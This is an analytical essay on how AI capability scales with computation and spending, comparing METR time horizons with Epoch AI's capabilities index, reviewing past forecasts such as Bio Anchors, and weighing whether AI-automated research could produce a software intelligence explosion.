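Value then follows a power law with an elasticity of a·k, which may be above or below one. If value grows faster than exponentially with intelligence, as Altman claims, the elasticity keeps rising, and eventually each extra dollar adds more value than the one before. Altman gives no measurements to support his claim, and his company depends on investors who believe it.

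Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, called the same curves proof of "poor but predictable scaling" in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, so by Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the computation required grows with the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the computation it requires grows as a fixed power rather than exponentially, but those powers are rarely above three. Ord argues that they would seldom call a problem tractable if the power were 20. He makes the same complaint about a chart that OpenAI published with its o1 model in 2024, where accuracy on competition mathematics rises in a straight line only because the computation axis is logarithmic. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that developers had already halved the error once by using a million times as much computation,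 and that doing so twice more was probably infeasible.

Ord thinks that Hoffmann and colleagues' results make matters worse, because their curve bends away from a power law. The curve for total loss does bend, because total loss cannot fall below the floor. But the part above the floor falls much faster as computation increases, with an exponent of 0.18 instead of 0.05. It is also unclear how much a small fall in loss improves a model. By Ord's own account, GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each a very noticeable advance on their predecessor, with about 70 times as much computation.

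Altman and Ord disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ord accepts that financial returns may grow faster than investment even if accuracy barely improves, and adds that this would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. The scaling laws cannot settle whether returns grow this way, because they relate computation to loss and don't measure the value of a lower loss.

### One scale that climbs steadily and one that doubles

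Two widely used measures of AI capability come closer to what users care about, and they give the same progress very different shapes.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many standard tests, or benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score on a test follows an S-curve:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI uses all the results together to estimate each model's capability and each test's difficulty and slope. This lets it compare models that never took the same test, if enough other models link them. As with Elo ratings, the starting point and unit size are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

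METR, a research organisation in California that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons instead. It gives each system more than a hundred software tasks and estimates how long a human expert would take on each. It then fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the system's predicted chance of success is 50 percent.

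The table compares time horizons and index values for three OpenAI models. The time horizons are as reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the index values are from Epoch AI.

| Model | Release | Capabilities Index | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours |

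The index rose by 24 points while the time horizon grew 45-fold, or about 4.4 points for each doubling of the horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives a rule of thumb of about five points per doubling for the 80 percent horizon. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At five points per doubling, the time horizon would double about every four months.

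Progress is thus roughly linear in time on one scale and exponential on the other. If computation grows exponentially, capability is logarithmic in computation on the first scale, as Altman described it, and follows a power law on the second. Neither shape is the true one, because a formula can convert one scale into the other:

time horizon = constant × 2^(index/5)

Time horizons at least have a natural zero and a familiar unit, so percentage changes in them are meaningful. But their exponential growth may still exaggerate how much the systems have improved. Suppose an AI system has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task. Halving that chance doubles the length of task it can complete with a 50% chance of success. If the mistake rate fell by a constant percentage each year, the time horizon would therefore grow exponentially.

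### Where the scales stop working

To place a system on its scale, METR needs tasks that the system fails as well as tasks it completes, and the best systems now complete some of its hardest tasks. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee points out. That range is too wide to show whether progress has recently sped up. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

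The measured time horizon also depends heavily on the chosen success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon is 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 percent success but only 27 minutes at 80 percent, about the same as for older models. If the chance of failure per minute were constant, the 80 percent horizon would be about an hour and a half. The model evidently fails some tasks for reasons other than their length.

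Epoch AI's index has a similar upper limit. When a model answers nearly everything correctly on the hardest tests, its capability could lie almost anywhere above their difficulty. The index also depends on which tests go into it. Anthropic calculates its own version. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that this version tracks METR's results well, perhaps because both rely heavily on programming tasks. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of work.

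Both organisations use tasks with clear instructions and answers that are easy to check. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, compared the resulting estimates with records OpenAI and Google have published of how their own staff use AI. In those records, the systems succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's allowance for vague or impossible requests. For the latest models, estimates based on capability indexes were 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

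Part of the gap arises because METR's times are those of a skilled programmer who is new to the problem, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have on METR's trend. Four months is a short record, but if the difference lasts, the gap would be in the rate of progress as well as the level.

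### An elasticity for AI

With those reservations, time horizons allow a rough comparison with the technologies in the cost records. The elasticity is again a ratio of growth rates, here doublings of the time horizon per year divided by doublings of training computation per year.

Epoch AI has estimated that the computation used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, or 2 to 2.3 doublings. METR (2026) estimated in January that the time horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, when its series begins, and every 88.6 days since 2024.

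The table also includes a four-month doubling time, which lies between those two. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a stricter test of the same kind, measuring what models can do without writing out any reasoning. On that test, the time horizon of frontier models has doubled roughly once a year since 2019, and GPT-5.5's was only about three minutes.

The third column allows for cheaper chips. If performance per dollar improves by 45 percent a year, which is in the middle of recent estimates for Nvidia's AI chips, a fivefold yearly increase in training computation raises spending on it about 3.4-fold. The last column uses effective computation, which also counts improvements in training methods. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third every year, a fivefold increase in computation is a 15-fold increase in effective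 computation.

| Doubling time of the horizon | Elasticity with respect to training computation | With respect to spending on it | With respect to effective computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days (since 2019) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 88.6 days (since 2024) | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 year (no written reasoning) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Whether AI progress has been sublinear or superlinear in investment therefore depends on the period, the task and how the input is defined. On METR's full series, time horizons have grown almost exactly in proportion to spending on training computation, an elasticity of about 1. That is similar to the elasticities of many technologies in the cost records and far below the figure of about 5 for chip density, though the chip figure is measured against research effort.

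All of these numbers are uncertain. Developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not published how much computation they used, and no reliable outside estimates exist, so the fivefold growth is an extrapolation from earlier models. If growth had slowed to threefold, the values in the first column would rise from 0.8 to 1.2 and from 1.8 to 2.6. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the measured horizons of recent models by up to a fifth, so the shortest doubling time is probably slightly too short.

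A more basic problem is that training computation is only one input. Companies have also spent more on researchers, data and experiments. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering. Such models use much more computation every time they run. The calculation omits this extra computation, which may partly explain the high elasticity since 2024. The elasticity with respect to effective computation comes closest to what a developer would gain by adding computation alone, but it also includes the effects of better data and longer reasoning.

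### More spending or better methods

Ord cites estimates by Epoch AI that training computation was growing fourfold a year, while better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year. Together these made effective computation grow 12-fold a year, with algorithms contributing a little over 40 percent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had found a similar rate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, though the figure could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months.

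Ord argues that such improvements leave the basic relation as bad as before, because they lower the cost of every result by the same factor without changing the exponent. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found an important exception in the transformer, the design behind current language models. They repeated experiments with older designs and concluded that most of the measured gain in efficiency since 2012 came from switching to the transformer. Its advantage grows with the amount of computation, so it did change the exponent. Most other innovations they tested did not, and at small scale efficiency had improved much more slowly than earlier work suggested. Progress from better methods is hard to separate from progress from greater spending, because the best-known improvement in method helped mainly developers who were also spending more.

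The latest dispute concerns Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data in the autumn of 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason. It judged that most of the acceleration by October 2026 probably came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

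If METR is right, efficiency has recently improved much faster than before. But for the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's judgement. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. This does not directly contradict METR, since spending covers far more than training computation. Naam adds that Anthropic had been behind its competitors and that part of its progress was catching up.

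Developing better methods also costs money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's estimate of how much, based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. METR estimated that each one-percent gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or 2,500 dollars. A 33-fold gain equals about 350 one-percent gains, so it would have cost somewhat less than a million dollars. METR calls its estimate very uncertain, and a method that speeds up training for a small model may do little for a large one.

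METR then gave six AI models up to 10,000 dollars per attempt to improve on an already very fast version. The best two improved it by about 1 and 1.5 percent, whereas people would have improved it by about 4 percent for the same money at METR's rate. Some of the models were better value than people on small budgets, but people became better value at a budget of between zero and 3,300 dollars, depending on the model. Returns on the money spent running these systems diminished faster than returns on human research, at least on this task.

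### Cheaper capability, costlier records

Altman says the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold every year, which, as he points out, is much faster than Moore's law. As an example, he says the price per token fell 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That would be roughly 40-fold a year, so the example does little to support the tenfold rate.

Better training methods and chips can explain only part of a tenfold yearly fall in price. If a given result needs a third of the training computation it needed a year earlier, and model size and training text shrink in proportion, the model becomes about 1.7 times smaller and cheaper to run. Chips that give 45 percent more performance per dollar raise the combined saving to about 2.5-fold a year. The remaining factor of four would have to come from other sources, such as training small models on extra text, running models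 more efficiently and accepting lower profit margins. Some of these savings are limited, because margins cannot stay below zero for long and extra text brings diminishing returns.

The cost of the best available results has risen. The computation used in a leading training run grows four- to fivefold a year while chips improve by 45 percent, so the cost of a leading run roughly triples each year. At that rate it grows about 240-fold in five years, whereas a tenfold yearly fall in the cost of using a given level of capability would reduce that cost 100,000-fold over the same period.

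## Forecasting AI by extending trends

People have used Moore's law to predict when AI will match human abilities since at least 1999. Every forecast of this kind assumes that a measured trend will continue and that a certain amount of the measured quantity is enough to produce a given ability. Several are now old enough for us to check at least some of their assumptions.

### From the brain to a date

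In 1999 Ray Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs about 10^16 operations a second, and used Moore's law to predict human-level AI in 2029 (Erdil, 2025, *What AI can currently do is not the story*). That year is still ahead, but enough hardware already exists. Erdil puts the brain at about 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, it performs about 10^24 operations in a person's first 30 years, or about a billion seconds, so that many should be enough to learn what an adult knows. Leading AI models passed that amount of training computation around 2023, yet people remained better at many tasks. Erdil concludes that the models' learning algorithms are still inferior to the brain's in many fields. Computation grew about as fast as Kurzweil needed, but matching the brain's computation was not enough to match its abilities.

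In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made a more elaborate forecast of when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to *Biological Anchors*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, she estimated how much computation the brain does and how much it would take to train a neural network that does as much, then allowed for better algorithms. Nobody knew which biological comparison was right, so she took a weighted average of several. The one that required the most computation was based on all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. She then estimated when AI developers would have enough computation, with a median date of about 2053.

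*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the same blog, compares her inputs with later data. Cotra expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and on the price of computation, but she expected algorithms to improve by 30 percent a year, and they improved by about 200 percent. Her underestimate of algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale.

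Cotra's main source found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Cotra assumed that progress would be slower on broader tasks that are harder to measure. According to the essay, it was faster, because researchers had already made the easy improvements in image recognition and had more left to find elsewhere.

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model that also allowed for AI's help with research, and its median date was 2043. When John Crox reran it in 2025 with the measured growth rates, it gave 2030. A rough calculation gives nearly the same date. On a logarithmic scale, 10.7-fold growth is 1.85 times as fast as 3.6-fold growth, so progress that would have taken 23 years, from 2020 to 2043, would instead take about twelve and a half years.

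The essay calls 2053 implausible because hardly anyone now expects such a late date, but current expectations could also be wrong. So far, only Cotra's inputs can be checked. A critic who writes as Nostalgebraist called her model a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's law would continue. He also warned, almost in passing, that her estimate for algorithms rested on very little research, and this warning turned out to matter much more.

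### A trend that ended when OpenAI published it

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 post better known as "AI and Compute", measured the computation used in the largest AI experiments. This computation grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, to the Go program AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.5 months. OpenAI warned that past trends could not show how long this growth would last, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop soon.

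In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) replied that experiments could not keep growing so fast for long. According to *On AI and Compute*, he noted that the computation a dollar buys was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly, so most of the increase came from companies spending more. Computation that doubles every 3.5 months grows almost 11-fold a year, so by Carey's figures, spending on the largest experiment must have grown six- to ninefold a year. At that pace, a company that spent 10 million dollars on an experiment would spend more than 70 billion on one five years later.

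AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* argued that if computation had been growing faster than anyone realised, then each unit of it had also produced less progress than anyone realised. This counts against the common reading of OpenAI's chart as a sign that very capable AI would arrive sooner.

Carey was right about the pace. Almost three years after OpenAI's post, *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* found that computation in the largest experiments had doubled less than once, when the trend implied nearly ten doublings. CSET's *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report from Georgetown University, calculated that the old trend would become unaffordable before 2030 even if computation per dollar doubled every two years. Training computation has since grown again, but its long-run doubling time has been five to six months. AI systems still improved greatly, so it would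 have been wrong to forecast that progress would end with the trend.

### Extending time horizons

Many forecasters now extend METR's time horizons instead. This has worked better so far, though the forecasts have tended to predict slower progress than occurred. If time horizons had doubled every 196.5 days, the average rate since 2019, they would have grown from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about an hour and a half by August 2025, but GPT-5's was about three hours. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* dates the speedup to around 2024, when developers began letting models use much more computation to work out each answer.

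Forecasts for the next few years already depend heavily on the choice of rate. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings above the 12 hours Claude Opus 4.6 reached in February 2026. AI would reach a working month in early 2028 if the doubling time is 196.5 days, or in early 2027 if it is 88.6 days, as it has been since 2024. METR would need harder tasks to tell which forecast was right.

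### The dispute over extending the lines

A sceptic has good reason, based on the cost records, to distrust these extrapolations. A doubling every 196.5 days is 3.6-fold growth a year, while output per dollar in DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, grew about 2.3-fold a year. Only a handful of the 53 improved by more than 12 percent a year. Even in computing, clock speeds and hard-disk prices abruptly stopped following their trends.

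AI's inputs also cannot keep multiplying. If a leading training run costs 1 billion dollars today and that cost keeps tripling each year, the leading run in ten years would cost 59 trillion dollars, about half of what the world economy now produces in a year.

Even if the measured trend continued, it might not carry over to useful work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine tenths of them reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to improve rapidly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics, than at the work that makes up most of the economy.

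People who extend trends can reply that others with good reasons to expect a slowdown have often expected it too soon. Chip designers knew about each limit on smaller transistors, but they found ways around most of them, and the number of transistors per chip kept growing for decades. Software is also a more relevant comparison for AI than chemicals or coal plants, and Singh and colleagues, who estimate rates of improvement from patents, find the fastest improvement in software.

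Cautious forecasts about AI have a poor record, too. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers how far their fields had come in 20 years, and extrapolated to human-level AI in a century or more. A year later, Frey and Osborne argued that computers could do only what programmers could spell out in rules. Erdil reproduces the AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, which doesn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions. Erdil accepts that extending a trend works well for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. For other tasks, he argues, it makes AI look permanently incapable until the ability suddenly appears.

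The historical examples on both sides are selective. People remember Moore's law because it lasted, and they remember the forecasts that AI has since overtaken. Asking what drives a particular trend is a better guide. Carey compared the growth of computation with its price and could see that OpenAI's exponential trend would end, without needing a general theory of exponential growth. The same approach works for time horizons.

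### What slower investment would do

Since 2019, time horizons have had an elasticity of about 0.8 with respect to training computation. If that holds,

doublings of the time horizon per year = 0.8 × doublings of computation per year

If computation grows fivefold a year, it doubles 2.32 times, so the time horizon doubles 1.86 times a year, or about every 196 days. If computation doubles each year, the time horizon doubles 0.8 times a year, or every 15 months. In the table, the time horizon starts at 12 hours and a working year is 2,000 hours. In the last row, spending stays constant, and computation grows only because chips give 45 percent more performance per dollar each year.

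| Yearly growth in computation | Doubling time of the horizon | Years to reach a working month | Years to reach a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 6.5 months | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 3-fold | 9.5 months | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| 2-fold | 15 months | 4.8 | 9.2 |
| 1.45-fold | 28 months | 8.9 | 17 |

The calculation assumes that training methods improve more slowly when computation grows more slowly. If methods instead keep cutting the computation needed for a given result to a third every year, regardless of how much companies spend, then doubling computation each year would increase effective computation sixfold each year. With an elasticity of about 0.5 with respect to effective computation, the time horizon would then double about every 10 months instead of every 15.

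Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a reason to expect methods to slow down as well. In their model, the time horizon depends on algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by training computation C. Efficiency improves according to the idea production function, but with the computation used for experiments, E, in place of researchers:

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ × A^(−β)

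In the long run A then grows λ/β times as fast as E. If E and C both grow at the rate g, and the time horizon is a power law in A × C with exponent γ, then

growth rate of the time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

In the data for OpenAI's models from 2018 to 2025, computation and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 1. At that elasticity, halving the growth of computation halves the growth of the time horizon.

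Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections from 2025, in which computation grows more slowly from about 2028. AI would then reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if computation kept to its old trend. The delay is seven years for an 80 percent success rate, because the tasks AI can complete that reliably are shorter to begin with, so more of the doublings in task length needed to reach a month come after the slowdown.

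Whitfill and colleagues tested their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained at several sizes with nearly the same methods. Within each family, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation, and a single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation in 30 data points. The line flattened somewhat for the largest language models, though less so after a correction for how efficiently each used its computation. They acknowledge that two families are a small sample. Their model also rules out the possibility that AI systems could replace experiments with better thinking.

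### Spending, power and chips

The evidence that growth in training computation must slow is much stronger than the evidence about when. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, so training runs that grow fivefold a year take up a rising share of it. Another estimate they cite suggests that only a tenth of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Starting from that share, a company whose total computation grew 3.3-fold a year could keep its largest run growing fivefold for about five and a half years by moving chips over from experiments. By then it would have no computation left for the experiments that produce better methods.

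Power and sites may run short earlier. American developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, and have cancelled projects worth $85 billion over three years. Gas turbines and the fast memory that AI chips need are already scarce. Shortages like these raise costs and delay construction, but suppliers can respond by building more factories.

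The limit on spending depends on how much revenue AI brings in. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, roughly as fast as the cost of a leading training run, but that investors still provide most of the money for research and computation. If AI raises revenue quickly, companies can pay for further growth themselves. If investors cut funding before then, growth in computation could fall to the rates in the lower rows of the table within a year or two.

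### When AI does the research

All the calculations so far treat research effort as something that people pay for. If AI systems could do the research themselves, better AI would mean more research effort, and progress might speed up without any growth in spending.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same hardware runs two such researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18 after that, and progress keeps slowing. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and a half and the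 third just over a month. Taken literally, this pattern makes efficiency infinite after eight months.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives the general condition from the idea production function, with E now standing for all research effort. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the efficiency of the software, A, then doubles the research effort, E. Replacing E with a multiple of A gives

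growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ/β is greater than one, and slows down if it is less than one. The same ratio gives a technology's elasticity with respect to research effort. The table sets λ to one and assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| λ/β | Estimate for | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
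| 5 | Chip density | 57% | 2.2 months |
| 1.4 | Image-recognition software | 82% | 3.5 months |
| 1 | (threshold) | 100% | 5 months |
| 0.83 | Chess software | 115% | 6.8 months |
| 0.3 | US economy | 500% | 67 years |

Forecasters should therefore expect an explosion if they think AI research resembles chip research, but an almost immediate slowdown in progress if they think it resembles research in the economy as a whole. The figure for chips may also be too high, because the gains attributed to chip researchers came partly from other fields.

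### Estimates for AI software

The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers record the gain from every change and the number of tests they run. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) puts the ratio for chess at 0.825, with a standard error of about 0.15, so it is probably below one but could be above. For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The other estimates are 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error), and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

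Each of these four higher estimates uses a single average growth rate and measures effort by the number of people publishing in the field. The figure for image recognition also measures how efficiently a model trains, while the condition concerns how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run. Epoch AI gives most weight to chess and concludes that the data are consistent with an explosion but not strong evidence for one. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses a default of 1.25 and allows for an error of about a factor of ten. Forethought is more confident that the ratio exceeds one, partly because the estimates leave out new abilities, which make each AI researcher better and not just able to run on less compute.

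The most serious objection is that AI research requires experiments as well as ideas, and experiments require computation. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill give an example in which computation accounts for two thirds of research effort and labour for one third. Doubling the number of AI researchers on fixed hardware then raises effort by only 26 percent, and the ratio that matters for an explosion is a third of λ/β. Their growth rates for one laboratory put λ/β at about 1, so the effective ratio is about 0.3, the same as for the American economy.

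Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This helps less if researchers have to test methods at full scale instead of learning what they need from small experiments, and the transformer, the greatest gain of recent years, showed much more of its advantage at large scale. Whitfill and a co-author tried to measure how far labour can replace computation in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

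An explosion would also end once software reached its limits. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software could become between a million and 10^16 times more efficient before then. Effective training computation has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this gain would equal 6 to 16 years of progress at the current rate. The efficiency range is an assumption, since nobody has measured how far AI software is from its limits.

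### A test with current AI

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough with today's AI, which does only part of the research. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds one:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is taken to be 1. In past data, multiplying computation by 2.7 (one unit on the natural logarithmic scale) goes with a gain of 6.5 points on Epoch AI's capability index, and better algorithms are assumed to have the same effect. The threshold for the remaining quantity, the increase in AI research productivity from each extra point of capability, is therefore 1/6.5,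 or about 15 percent. An increase of that size is just enough to produce another point.

One estimate of how close the industry is to self-sustaining acceleration compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in that period, studies could not show that AI helped programmers. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that it makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold for acceleration to sustain itself. At that rate, a one-point gain leads to a further gain of a little over half a point, then a third of a point, and so on. The total, including the first point, is about 2.3 points. AI can therefore speed up its own development considerably without the process sustaining itself. This is compatible with METR's judgement that Anthropic's use of AI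 explains most of its recent acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is too high, and it covers only the part of research that people do. A METR survey of technical workers put the gain at 1.4- to 2-fold, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point. But the threshold is uncertain too. By one estimate they list, algorithms improve tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 percent, so 9 percent would exceed it. However, OpenAI says the share of its research computation used for AI programming grew 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return.

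The 9 percent is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so the figure for the latest models may be closer to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to keep rising, but warn of short-lived spurts. AI might quickly improve the parts of training that are easy to test, such as the low-level code that runs on the chips. If that code already runs at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed, and progress then depends on the parts that AI cannot yet improve.

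### Current forecasts and what they assume

The economist Daron Acemoglu gave one of the slower forecasts in 2024, estimating that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7 percent over ten years. Erdil objects that this covers only better versions of what AI could already do. His own estimate starts from the computation people have used on AI so far, which he puts at 10^26 to 10^30 operations, and assumes that finding algorithms as good as the brain's could take up to 10^45. A thousandfold increase in the total by 2030 would cover about a fifth of the remaining orders of magnitude. He halves that to allow for errors in the model, which gives a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030. He then says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more computation.

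One of the faster forecasts came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said in May 2026 that there was a 60 percent chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a METR study of August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that growth in effective computation would triple by 2029, while superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, gave 8 percent.

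| Forecast | Date or probability | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu: output rises 0.7% | Over ten years | AI gains no major new abilities |
| Cotra's original model: transformative AI | About 2053 | Effective computation grows 3.6-fold a year |
| Month-long tasks, 50% success | 2033 | Computation slows from about 2028, and methods slow with it |
| Month-long tasks, 50% success | 2029 | Computation grows at its 2018–2025 pace |
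| Davidson's model with newer data: human-level AI | 2030 | Effective computation grows 10.7-fold a year and AI helps with research |
| Clark: AI able to build its successor | 60% by the end of 2028 | AI can soon do all the work of AI research |
| Growth in effective computation triples | 8% to 20% by 2029 | Strong feedback, or much faster growth in inputs |

The forecasts concern different events, so more than one could be right. AI might build its own successor in 2028, and progress could still slow down afterwards if λ/β is below one or experiments become the bottleneck. AI might also be able to complete month-long software tasks years before it has much effect on the economy.

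Better data would narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI systems, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Outsiders have rough estimates of how fast algorithms improve, partial estimates of how spending is divided, and almost no data on AI's share of advances.
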